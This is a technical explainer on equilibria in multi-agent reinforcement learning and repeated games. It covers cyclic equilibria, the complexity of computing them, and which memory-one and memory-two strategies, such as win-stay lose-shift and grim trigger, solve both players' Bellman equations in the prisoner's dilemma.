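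| Nash value of the stage game | No | Not in general | Yes | Defect, if the rule looks only at the stage game |
| Kant-Q: the best action if everyone takes it | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Cooperate |

The three contractions have unique solutions because they replace the partner's reward with an assumption that the partner is hostile, helpful or identical. Each player can then solve its own equation alone.

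### Why an equilibrium exists but may be hard to reach

Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that every finite discounted Markov game has a Markov perfect equilibrium. One argument starts from any pair of policies and lets each player shift some probability toward actions that would do better against the other's current policy. A small change in the starting pair makes only a small change in the result, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one pair unchanged. That pair is an equilibrium because neither player has a better action to shift toward.

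This argument allows several such pairs, and it doesn't imply that repeating the adjustment will lead to any of them, because the adjustment could cycle around an equilibrium forever.

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, built a very small game in which this kind of failure occurs. There are two states and γ = 3/4. Player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 acts in state 2. Whoever acts can keep the turn or send it to the other player:

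| Action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

No pair of deterministic policies is stable. If player 1 always sends, player 2 does best to send the turn back, to collect another 3 when player 1 sends again. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep as well, and if player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send. In the only equilibrium where policies depend just on the state, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Randomising is surprising here, because the players never move at the same time and neither has private information.

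Value iteration is the procedure of repeatedly putting guesses into the right-hand side. Starting from 0, and letting whoever acts take its better action, it gives:

| Step | Player 1: keep / send | Choice | Player 2: keep / send | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | Keep | 1 / 0 | Keep |
| 2 | 1.75 / 2.25 | Send | 1.75 / 0 | Keep |
| 3 | 2.69 / 3.94 | Send | 2.31 / 2.81 | Send |
| 4 | 3.95 / 1.27 | Keep | 3.11 / 3.23 | Send |
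| 5 | 3.96 / 2.21 | Keep | 3.43 / 2.43 | Keep |
| 6 | 3.97 / 3.91 | Keep | 3.57 / 1.82 | Keep |
| 7 | 3.98 / 5.18 | Send | 3.68 / 1.36 | Keep |

Step 7 has the same choices as step 2, and the pattern then repeats every five steps. Minimax and Friend-Q do settle on fixed choices in this game, but those choices are not equilibria. Minimax has both players keep and Friend-Q has both send, and in either case player 1 would gain by switching.

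At the equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth exactly 4 to whoever is acting. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that no tie-breaking rule can pick the right mixture of the two from the action values alone, because for every game of this type, another game has the same action values at its equilibrium but a different equilibrium policy.

We can construct a second game here by adding 0.25 to each player's reward for sending and to each player's reward when the other keeps. At the equilibrium, both players now send with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3, but every action value is the same as before because the higher rewards exactly offset the lower values of the states that follow. A learner with perfect action values couldn't tell which of the two games it was in, so it couldn't know which probability to use. In an MDP, the optimal action values are all an agent needs to act optimally.

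### Cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues propose keeping value iteration and reinterpreting its output. If value iteration cycles through a set of policies, the players can follow that cycle in reverse order, because each step of value iteration works out what to do one round earlier. In the keep-or-send game, the five pairs of choices become a timetable that both players know. Neither player can gain by departing from it at any point, so it is an equilibrium, but its policies depend on the time as well as the state. Having the turn is worth more at every point in the cycle than in the random equilibrium, where it is worth 4.

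A cyclic policy changes its action on schedule whatever the partner did, so a cyclic equilibrium is not a form of reciprocity like tit-for-tat, which changes its action in response to the partner's.

The researchers also generated thousands of random games in which the players took turns. In 99.99% of them, value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 steps, counting a single repeated policy as a cycle of one. When players moved simultaneously, a version of value iteration based on correlated equilibrium, in which a referee privately recommends an action to each player, found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions, none of the methods they tried reached a stationary equilibrium, one whose policies do not depend on the time.

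### How hard is it to compute an equilibrium?

Value iteration can fail to find stationary equilibria, and there is strong evidence that no other method can find them quickly for every game. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that approximating a Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no one knows a fast general method for finding it. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

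A coarse correlated equilibrium is an easier target in one-round games, where standard methods find one quickly. A referee draws a pair of actions and recommends one to each player, and neither player could gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding the stationary version for Markov games is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PPAD. This holds even with two players who take turns, γ = 1/2 and a fixed margin of error, if the equilibrium has to hold from every state.

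The proof turns a circuit into a game. Each value in the circuit becomes the probability that a player chooses one of two actions in a particular state, and the rewards are set so that these probabilities must satisfy the circuit's gates near equilibrium. A fast way to solve the game would therefore also solve the circuit quickly. Because only one player acts in each state, correlation makes no difference, and the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

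Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, show that the difficulty remains in games where one player controls every transition and correlation matters. They had hoped to find a contraction for this case, but their hardness result implies that a well-behaved one would put all of PPAD inside another class of problems, which researchers consider unlikely.

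Policies that also depend on the round number are much easier to compute. One can choose a distant final round, solve it as a one-round game, and work backward, since discounting makes later rounds negligible. Daskalakis and colleagues show how to learn such policies from a manageable number of sample games if the players share a source of random numbers. But in the prisoner's dilemma, working backward from a final round gives defection in every round, so this method does not find the cooperative equilibria.

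These hardness results concern the worst case as games grow, but the four-state dilemma is small enough that we can check all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies by hand.

### What ordinary learners approach

If stationary equilibria are hard to compute in general, we shouldn't expect simple learning algorithms to find them in every game. In *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, D'Andrea and Light (2026) instead ask what such algorithms are guaranteed to approach, even if their policies never converge.

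Their answer uses regret, which is how much more a player could have earned by acting differently. In a repeated one-round game, regret compares what a player earned with what the best fixed action would have earned. In a Markov game, a different action would have changed the later states and what the partner learned, so what would have happened can't be worked out from the record of play. D'Andrea and Light use a narrower comparison, asking at each visit to a state what a player would have gained by taking another action once, if everyone then followed the policies they held at that moment. A player has no regret if, for every state, no single action would have brought a lasting average gain over all visits to that state.

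When every player's regret vanishes in this sense, the long-run record of states and policies approaches a probability distribution over states and pairs of policies, called a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. Under this distribution, a player who sees the state, but not which pair of policies is in use, can't gain on average by replacing its current action with a fixed one.

For example, suppose two players can invest in a shared project. In the good state each player earns 1 per round, and in the bad state 0. Investing costs 1/2. In the bad state, the chance of moving to the good state is 1/3 if one player invests and 2/3 if both do. In the good state, the chance of staying there is 3/4 whether or not anyone invests, so no one does. With γ = 0.8, a player in the bad state wants to invest only if its partner invests with probability below 1/2. The game has three Markov perfect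 equilibria, which differ in what happens in the bad state: only the first player invests, only the second does, or each invests with probability 1/2.

Learners may reach none of the three equilibria. Suppose that in the bad state, half the time player 1 invests with probability 2/3 while player 2 doesn't invest, and half the time the roles are reversed. Neither pair of policies is an equilibrium. Player 1 would gain about 0.04 by always investing when player 2 doesn't invest, but would lose about 0.04 by always investing when player 2 invests with probability 2/3. These cancel out, so always investing brings no average gain, and never investing brings a loss. The mixture therefore meets D'Andrea and Light's definition, with each player investing a third of the time. The investment rates that meet this definition form a two-dimensional region around the three equilibria.

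D'Andrea and Light prove that two common kinds of learner approach this set in any finite discounted game, under mild conditions. The first, an actor-critic method, learns continuously and has to see its partner's actions. It keeps a running estimate of the value of the current policies (the critic) and uses it to adjust its own policy (the actor). The second, a policy-gradient method, updates its policy between episodes and needs to see only the states and its own actions and rewards. Its expected regret falls at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of episodes. They also show that the set can't be made any smaller without further assumptions, by constructing, for every distribution in the set, learners with vanishing regret that converge to that distribution.

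If the policies converge and play keeps returning to every state, the limit is a Markov perfect equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, this does not determine whether the players cooperate. Two players who always defect are in such an equilibrium, and so are two grim-trigger players at γ = 0.9, so vanishing regret is compatible with earning either 0 or 30.

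## Which strategies solve both players' equations in the repeated prisoner's dilemma?

Usui and Ueda checked all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies and found that only three solve the coupled Bellman equations over a range of discount factors when both players use them: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. The last two sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat, the best-known cooperative strategy, solves the equations only at a single discount factor, and only for certain payoffs.

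### How to test a strategy

If both players use the same strategy, we know what the partner will do in each of the four states. We can then calculate the value of both actions in each state, assuming both players follow the strategy in later rounds. The strategy solves both equations if the action it prescribes has the higher value in every state.

The eight values contain at most four different numbers. An action's value is the coming round's payoff plus the discounted value of the next state, and the coming pair of actions determines both. Calculating one number for each pair of actions is therefore enough. In the running example with γ = 0.9, they are:

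| Strategy used by both | Both cooperate | Player defects, partner cooperates | Player cooperates, partner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 31 | 26 | 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 16.3 | 13.7 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 30 | 28.3 | 23.3 | 27 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

A player should compare the first two numbers in the row if its partner is about to cooperate, and the last two if its partner is about to defect. "Always cooperate" fails because the partner is always about to cooperate, and defecting is then worth 31 while cooperating is worth 30.

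Win-stay lose-shift solves both players' equations. The strategy cooperates after CC or DD, when the partner is also about to cooperate and cooperating (30) beats defecting (28.3). It defects after CD or DC, when the partner is also about to defect and defecting (27) beats cooperating (23.3).

### Why only three strategies pass

Usui and Ueda solve the sixteen cases one at a time, but a shorter argument gives the same answer. A player's best action depends only on what its partner is about to do. If we leave ties aside for now, the best action must therefore be the same in any two states where the partner is about to take the same action.

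In any solution, both players take the same action in the round after one of them defects alone. If the strategy told one to cooperate and the other to defect, both would be acting optimally only if cooperating were the best answer to defection and defecting were the best answer to cooperation. But after CC, two players with the same strategy take the same action, so matching that action must be the best answer to it, which contradicts one of those two conditions. Requiring the same action from both players after a one-sided defection leaves eight strategies.

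Four of these eight cooperate after a one-sided defection. A player who defects against a partner that is about to cooperate would earn 4 instead of 3, and both players would still cooperate in the next round. Cooperating can't lead to anything better, so no player would cooperate.

The remaining four strategies all defect after a one-sided defection. They differ in what they do after the players have matched:

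| After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection | Strategy | Solves both equations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Win-stay lose-shift | If γ > (T − R)/(R − P) |
| Cooperate | Defect | Grim trigger | If γ > (T − R)/(T − P) |
| Defect | Defect | Always defect | Always |
| Defect | Cooperate | No common name | Never |

Two players using the last strategy would alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The strategy fails because a player that defects when it is supposed to cooperate gains 1 immediately and loses nothing later, since mutual defection follows either way.

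Always defect passes at every γ because the partner defects whatever happens, and P is greater than S.

### Where the thresholds come from

If two win-stay lose-shift players have been cooperating and one defects once before returning to the strategy, the defector earns T in that round. The players' last actions now differ, so both defect and earn P. Their actions then match, so both cooperate again and earn R from then on.

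Had the player not defected, it would have earned R throughout. Only two rounds differ, so the defection gains T − R in the first and loses R − P in the second, discounted by γ. The loss outweighs the gain if

$$\gamma\,(R-P) > T-R,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma>\frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

In the running example, a player who defects gains 1 in the current round and loses 3 in the next, so the threshold for γ is 1/3. At γ = 0.9, the discounted loss is 2.7, which exceeds the gain by 1.7, so defecting earns 28.3 instead of 30.

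Under grim trigger, the player loses R − P in every later round, for a total discounted loss of γ(R − P)/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to the same gain of T − R gives a threshold of γ = (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/4 in the running example. Grim trigger can therefore deter players who are slightly too impatient for win-stay lose-shift to work.

That extra deterrence lowers both players' payoffs if either defects by mistake. From state DD at γ = 0.9, two win-stay lose-shift players can expect 30 each, while two grim-trigger players can expect 0. Both strategies solve the equations, because once grim-trigger players have stopped cooperating, neither gains by starting again alone.

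With the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, win-stay lose-shift is never a solution. A player who defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round, the only round in which both players defect. Deterring defection would therefore require γ to be at least 1, but γ is always below 1. Grim trigger is a solution if γ is above 1/2.

Usui and Ueda tested the theory by training a Q-learner against a fixed partner, with T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. The thresholds for γ are then 2/3 for win-stay lose-shift and 2/5 for grim trigger. At γ = 0.9, the learner learned its partner's strategy in both cases. At γ = 0.2, it should have learned to always defect against either partner. It did so against win-stay lose-shift, but it learned grim trigger against grim trigger.

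The discrepancy arose because the learner could rarely try defecting after mutual cooperation. Its first defection ended cooperation for good, so it updated the value of that action only once per game. With a learning rate of 0.2, one update raises the estimate from 0 to 1.2, but the correct value is 6.25. When Usui and Ueda had the partner make a mistake in 1% of rounds, the players occasionally returned to mutual cooperation, and the learner correctly learned to always defect. So a Q-learner may fail to find a best reply even to a fixed partner if that partner's strategy prevents it from revisiting some states.

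### Why tit-for-tat fails

When two players use tit-for-tat and one has just defected alone, the other can get 30 by forgiving but only 16.3 by retaliating. Tit-for-tat retaliates, so it prescribes the wrong action in that state.

Tit-for-tat also prescribes the wrong action after mutual defection. Two players who follow it from there defect forever and earn 0. If one of them cooperated once, they would take turns exploiting each other, which would be worth 13.7 to the player who cooperated first, even though that player loses 1 at the start.

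Changing the payoffs seldom makes tit-for-tat a solution. After a one-sided defection, one tit-for-tat player cooperates and the other defects, and the elimination argument shows that no solution without ties can have this pattern. The same argument rules out every deterministic memory-one strategy that reacts only to the partner's last action. Such a strategy would have to act the same way after CD, where the partner defected, as after DC, where the partner cooperated, so it would not react to the partner at all.

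Tit-for-tat solves both equations in one exceptional case, when T + S = R + P and γ = (T − R)/(R − S). The running example meets the payoff condition because cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. The required discount factor is then 1/4. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates loses 1 now and gains 4 a round later, which is worth 1 today. The player is therefore indifferent between its actions in every state, so every policy is a best reply, including tit-for-tat. Always cooperating becomes strictly better if γ is slightly higher, and always defecting does if γ is slightly lower.

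Economists knew of this fragility long before researchers applied it to learning. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the exact conditions under which a pair of tit-for-tat strategies is subgame perfect. They found the same sensitivity to the discount factor in all nontrivial equilibria of reactive strategies, the family that includes tit-for-tat. In their view, this sensitivity appears to rule out such equilibria as reasonable solutions.

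That verdict depends on testing behavior after every possible history. Reactive strategies remain useful under the weaker requirement of a Nash equilibrium, which tit-for-tat can meet. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies strategies that react to the partner's last n actions and never defect first. It identifies which of these can sustain full cooperation in a Nash equilibrium, and shows that the result holds even if the partner has a longer memory. A designer who expects no mistakes could reasonably accept one of these strategies. Learners that explore will defect by accident, so the stricter test matters for them.

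### Are the three solutions subgame perfect?

Usui and Ueda checked only the four possible outcomes of the last round, whereas subgame perfection covers every possible history. They noted that their three solutions are known to be subgame perfect and that tit-for-tat is not. They still expected their condition to be weaker than subgame perfection, and left the relation between the two for later work.

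*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) shows that if the partner's strategy uses only the last n rounds, a player that can remember more than n rounds has the same optimal strategy as one that remembers n. Each of the three solutions, together with a rule for the first round, therefore gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

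*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves this directly for always defect and win-stay lose-shift. The proof for win-stay lose-shift uses the one-deviation principle. If a player can never gain by changing one action and then returning to its strategy, it can't gain from any longer series of changes either. Because of this principle, comparing a single defection with continued cooperation was enough to find the thresholds above.

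### What changes when players remember two rounds?

Two rounds of memory give sixteen states and 65,536 deterministic strategies, too many for Ueda to check one by one as in the memory-one case. Instead, he derives a condition that every symmetric solution must meet and finds three new strategies that satisfy the equations.

The condition extends the argument against tit-for-tat. If two histories end in the same round and the partner is about to take the same action after both, the player's best action must also be the same. So after a round in which both players took the same action, their next action can't depend on which of them defected alone in the round before that. This excludes a strategy that other researchers designed to repair tit-for-tat by combining it with its opposite.

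One of Ueda's solutions is called All-or-None. A player cooperates only if, in each of the last two rounds, both players did the same thing. Suppose two such players have been cooperating and one defects:

| Round | Player | Partner | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 4 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 0 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 0 |
| 4 onwards | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 per round |

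In round 3 the players still remember the mismatch in round 1, so they defect again. By round 4 they remember only two rounds of mutual defection and cooperate again. At γ = 0.9, the whole sequence is worth 0.729 × 30 + 4, or about 25.9, compared with 30 for not defecting.

Each player also does better by carrying out the punishment. In round 2, the remaining rounds are worth 24.3 to a player that defects as prescribed. If it cooperated instead, it would lose 1 and create a new mismatch, which would restart the two rounds of defection and reduce that value to 20.9.

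The punishment lasts twice as long as under win-stay lose-shift, so All-or-None needs less patience. Defecting doesn't pay if

$$(\gamma+\gamma^2)(R-P)>T-R$$

The threshold in the running example is about 0.264, compared with 1/3 for win-stay lose-shift. The difference matters more with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where no deterministic memory-one strategy can both sustain cooperation and recover from mistakes. Players who remember two rounds can have a strategy that does both, with a threshold of about 0.618.

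Ueda's other two solutions are delayed versions of grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. Each applies the usual rule to the round before last and ignores the most recent round. In effect, the players play two separate games, one in odd rounds and one in even rounds. Each game is played every second round, so γ² replaces γ in the thresholds. In the running example, delayed grim trigger requires γ above 1/2 and delayed win-stay lose-shift requires γ above about 0.577. The players must be more patient than under the undelayed strategies because punishment comes a round later.

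Ueda's result on longer memory implies that the three memory-one solutions remain solutions when players can remember two rounds, so there are at least six symmetric solutions with two rounds of memory. Longer memory adds equilibria without removing any, which makes it harder to predict what two learners will do.

### More than one solution when cooperation is dominant

Rewarding cooperation enough to make it the better action whatever the partner does still leaves more than one solution, as *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (Komatsu, 2026) shows. In his simulations, a player earns 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for cooperating alone and 0 for mutual defection, so every player should cooperate in a single round.

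The repeated game has three symmetric deterministic memory-one solutions. Always cooperate is a solution at every γ. Win-stay lose-shift is a solution if γ is above (S − P)/(R − P), which is 1/3 with these payoffs. The third is the alternating strategy, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Komatsu calls it Frequent Handshake. It is never a solution in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is one here if γ is above (S − P)/(R − S), which is 1/2 with these payoffs.

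Two Frequent Handshake players alternate between earning 3 and 0, an average of 1.5 per round, when they could earn 3 every round. Yet neither gains by changing course alone. Suppose γ = 0.95 and both have just cooperated, so the partner is about to defect. If the player also defects, it earns 0 and both cooperate in the next round, for a total discounted payoff of about 29.2. If it cooperates instead, it earns 1, but the mismatch makes both defect in the next round, which delays mutual cooperation and lowers the total to about 28.8.

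After mutual defection, the strategy requires both players to cooperate, and they are willing to because 3 is now more than 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, the strategy fails at this step because T is greater than R.

Komatsu then trained pairs of independent Q-learners with γ = 0.95 for 10 million rounds, resetting the state at random every 100 rounds. He varied how much the learners explored at first and whether their starting values slightly favored one of the strategies, by giving its actions a value of 1 and all others 0. Exploration gradually declined to a rate of 0.002. He ran each combination 1,000 times and counted the trials in which both learners ended with the same strategy:

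| Starting values | Initial exploration rate | Always cooperate | Win-stay lose-shift | Frequent Handshake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Favor win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Favor Frequent Handshake | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All zero | 0.02 | 823 | 64 | 13 |
| Favor win-stay lose-shift | 0.02 | 1 | 999 | 0 |
| Favor Frequent Handshake | 0.02 | 0 | 7 | 993 |

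Learners that began by acting entirely at random always ended up cooperating unconditionally, whatever their starting values. Komatsu suggests this is because a randomly acting partner doesn't respond to the past, so cooperating is best in every state, as in a single round. When learners explored little, their starting values almost completely determined the outcome.

The 993 trials that ended in Frequent Handshake show that learners can stay in a wasteful equilibrium, but Komatsu started the learners near it. The 13 trials with neutral starting values are better evidence that learners can reach it on their own, and suggest that they rarely do. Komatsu points out that if learners in a more complex environment kept defecting, it would be hard to tell whether they had reached an equilibrium of this kind or had not finished learning.

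### Exploration, unequal strategies and imperfect information

The thresholds above assume that players never act at random. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude* shows that win-stay lose-shift remains a solution in the prisoner's dilemma if exploration is rare enough. Let ε be the probability that the partner takes the action with the lower value. In the running example, it is worth 3 − 8ε more to enter a round in which both players intend to cooperate than one in which both intend to defect. Cooperating now, when the partner also intends to cooperate, raises the probability of entering the better kind of round from ε to 1 − ε. Cooperation is therefore worth its cost of 1 if

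$$0.9\,(1-2\epsilon)(3-8\epsilon)>1$$

This holds for any ε below 1/6. With more exploration, the partner's response becomes too unreliable to deter defection. At ε = 1/2 the partner acts at random, and always defect is the only solution left. Heavy exploration thus favors unconditional defection in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas it favors unconditional cooperation in Komatsu's game.

Usui and Ueda looked only for pairs of identical strategies and left open whether two different strategies can each be the best reply to the other. In the running example at γ = 0.9, no two different deterministic memory-one strategies do this, so the restriction to identical strategies excludes nothing there. The restriction to deterministic strategies is more serious, because a player may randomize whenever two actions tie, and the sixteen cases leave out strategies that randomize.

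In the prisoner's dilemma, every solution except always defecting also requires each player to know exactly what both players did in earlier rounds. Without any memory of past actions, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Even with this knowledge, the equations do not determine which solution two learners will reach.

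## What must players observe for cooperation to be an equilibrium?

A self-interested player has a reason to cooperate only if defecting now would reduce its later rewards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, only the partner can cause that reduction, so the partner must observe something that depends on what the player did. The simplest option is to observe the previous round's actions. Players can also base their actions on their own rewards, a partner's reputation or the condition of a shared environment.

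### Players without memory

Suppose neither player can observe past actions. The game then has a single state, and a policy is a probability of cooperating in each round. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in the current round and doesn't change how likely the partner is to cooperate in the next, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium at every γ. *Recitation 5 Notes* (Gitmez, 2017) gives the general rule that if players can't respond to the past, the equilibria of a repeated game are those of the single round, played repeatedly.

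Giving only one player a memory doesn't make cooperation an equilibrium. That player could make cooperation worthwhile for its partner by playing tit-for-tat. But a partner without memory can only cooperate unconditionally, and the best reply to that is to defect. Learners without memory sometimes cooperate, but they aren't playing best replies when they do.

### Which facts belong in the state?

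In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the state. The state can be a record of past play if the current state and actions determine the probabilities of the next state and the rewards. The players' last pair of actions meets this requirement, so grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift can be Markov perfect equilibria of the game whose four states are the possible pairs of actions.

Economists often use "Markov" more strictly. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, derive the state from the payoffs instead of choosing it. They group two histories together if, when the other players ignore the difference between them, each player would rank its future plans the same way after both. The state is the coarsest grouping that meets this condition. In a shared fishery, the number of fish left is part of the state because it affects future catches, but who caught fish in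 the past is not. In the repeated dilemma, all histories form one group, so mutual defection is again the only Markov perfect equilibrium.

Grim trigger fails this stricter test because it relies on what Maskin and Tirole call "bootstrapping", where each player responds to the last round only because the other does. They prefer to exclude such strategies because the remaining ones are simpler, the model usually has fewer equilibria, and "bygones are bygones". They don't consider history-dependent behavior irrational or uninteresting. The two uses of "Markov" are therefore compatible, but the claim that the repeated dilemma has no cooperative Markov equilibrium is true only if the state leaves out past actions.

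Even a payoff-relevant state can reveal what players did. If a fish stock grows predictably, its exact size shows whether anyone has overfished. Gitmez points out that two fishermen could threaten to catch everything unless exactly 137 fish remain. Random growth sometimes makes such threats unworkable, but no general rule guarantees this.

### The folk theorem

Patient players who can observe past actions have many equilibria. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that if two players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give them any achievable pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than the other could hold it to. The players follow an agreed pattern of actions and punish anyone who departs from it.

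The pattern doesn't have to be fair. Suppose that in the running example player 1 cooperates in every round, while player 2 cooperates only in odd rounds. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. At γ = 0.9, the arrangement is worth about 11 to player 1 and 35 to player 2, starting from an odd round. Player 1 loses 1 in every even round, but continuing is still worth about 8.9 to it at the start of such a round, whereas defecting would bring 0 in that round and 0 in every later round.

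These players need to observe slightly more than the last pair of actions. When player 2 has just defected alone, player 1 must know whether the round was odd or even, because only an even-round defection was part of the agreement.

The theorem allows this equilibrium alongside equal cooperation and permanent defection, and gives no reason to expect one over the others. Gitmez describes the strict version of Markov perfect equilibrium as a response to having so many equilibria, but in the repeated dilemma it removes every cooperative one. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that adding memory makes cooperative equilibria possible but leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium, so learners with memory may still never learn to cooperate.

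### A known last round

Observing the past doesn't help if both players know when the game will end, because backward induction (reasoning back from the last round) still rules out cooperation. MIT's *Repeated Games* shows that once the players know they will defect in the final round, that round adds the same amount to all four payoffs of the round before it, which is therefore still a prisoner's dilemma. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to defect after every history.

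Whether the players know the length of the game matters more than the length itself. Two grim-trigger players can expect 30 each in an open-ended game that lasts ten rounds on average. If the players know the game lasts exactly ten rounds, cooperating throughout would also earn them 30 each, but in equilibrium they get 0.

*Reputation and Repeated Games* shows that Nash equilibrium doesn't allow any cooperation here, even though it permits threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out. Two strategies that lead to cooperation in the last round can't be in equilibrium, because either player could gain by defecting in that round instead, with no later round in which to be punished. The same reasoning then rules out cooperation in the round before, and so on back to the first.

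Backward induction rules out cooperation because a single round of the dilemma has only one equilibrium. Duke University's *Repeated games* gives players two ways to defect and considers using one of them as a threat. In a simple version with the usual payoffs, each player can also attack. A player that attacks alone loses 1 and its victim loses 3, while if both attack, each loses 2. Mutual attack is then a second equilibrium of the single round, because the best reply to an attack is to attack back. If the game lasts two rounds, the players can cooperate in the first, then defect in the second if both cooperated and attack otherwise. A player that defects in the first round gains 1 but loses 2 in the next, or 1.8 after discounting at γ = 0.9, so both players cooperate in the first round even though they know the second is the last.

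A little uncertainty about the partner can also restore cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a long finite game can have equilibria with payoffs close to any that the folk theorem allows, if there is a small chance that players' payoffs differ in a suitable way from those specified in the game. A player might then cooperate early because its partner may prefer to reciprocate.

### A two-period example that depends on a tie

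Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, use a two-period game to argue that policies should depend on past actions even when players can see the whole current state. In period 1, player A can lower its own payoff by 0.1 to raise player B's by 1. A coin flip then chooses one of two states, and B receives 10 in one and 0 in the other, whatever either player does. In period 2, B can raise A's payoff by 9 without lowering its own.

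If B can remember period 1, it can help A only if A helped first. A then pays 0.1 to gain 9. If B's policy depends only on the coin flip, A's help can't influence B, so A keeps its 0.1. A numerical search over all deterministic equilibria found five possible pairs of payoffs:

| What B does in period 2 | Does A help in period 1? | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never helps | No | 0 | 5 |
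| Helps in one of the two states | No | 4.5 | 5 |
| Always helps | No | 9 | 5 |
| Helps in one state, and only if A helped | Yes | 4.4 | 6 |
| Helps in both states, but only if A helped | Yes | 8.9 | 6 |

The first three rows need no memory, and B gets 5 in all of them. Memory therefore lets B earn 1 more, but it doesn't improve A's best result, which is 9 when B helps unconditionally.

The example requires B to be exactly indifferent about helping in period 2. If helping lowered B's payoff by even 0.01, B would never help in the last period, so A wouldn't help in the first. If helping raised B's payoff by 0.01, B would always help, and A would again have no reason to help. Maskin and Tirole discuss a game of the same kind and treat it as a degenerate case because the second player is indifferent.

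Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, prove a more general result for games in which only one player moves at a time and all players, except perhaps one, have limited memory. They add small random changes to each player's payoffs, which only that player can see. These changes break ties, so a player will respond to an irrelevant past event only if some later player will respond to it too. Because memory is limited, this chain must end, so only Markov equilibria survive.

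Their argument does not apply when players move simultaneously, as in the repeated dilemma, because each player's response to the past can then give the other a reason to respond in the same round. After a one-sided defection, a win-stay lose-shift player at γ = 0.9 prefers defecting by 3.7, because its partner is about to defect as well. A small change in payoffs wouldn't alter that choice, so cooperation withstands such changes better in the repeated dilemma than in the two-period example.

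Lu and colleagues also tried a compact substitute for a full record of the past. In a game of twenty steps, two Q-learners took turns deciding whether to give up 1 unit of reward so that the other would gain 100. When they could observe only the time and whose turn it was, they learned never to help and both earned 0. The researchers then gave each learner one unit of virtual money, which it could transfer to the other in return for help, and added the balances to the state. Both learners now helped at every opportunity and earned 990 each. The balances carry information about the past, but the rules also obliged a learner to help once the other had paid, so the experiment is better evidence that enforceable contracts support cooperation than that memory alone does.

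### When the environment responds to defection

Players may not need to observe their partner if defection damages an environment they share. Geng and colleagues analyze a donation game with two states. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by c, but it raises the partner's payoff by b_A in the productive state A and only b_B in the degraded state B. The next state is A if both players cooperate and B otherwise.

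Suppose the partner always cooperates. A player that defects saves c now but receives b_B instead of b_A in the next round. If it then returns to cooperating, the environment recovers and nothing else changes. Defecting doesn't pay if

$$\gamma\,(b_A-b_B)>c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma>\frac{c}{b_A-b_B}$$

With c = 1, b_A = 4 and b_B = 2, the threshold is 1/2. If b_B is 3, the threshold rises to 1, which γ can't exceed, so unconditional cooperation is impossible in equilibrium. The action values at γ = 0.9, if both players cooperate in all later rounds, show the difference:

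| State and action | b_B = 2 | b_B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| A, defect | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| B, cooperate | 28 | 29 |
| B, defect | 27.2 | 29.1 |

In the ordinary repeated dilemma, the benefit is the same after every history, so defecting against an unconditional cooperator doesn't lower the defector's later payoffs. Here it does, because defection changes the environment, even if the partner doesn't react. Two players who always cooperate are then in equilibrium even if neither observes the state or anything else.

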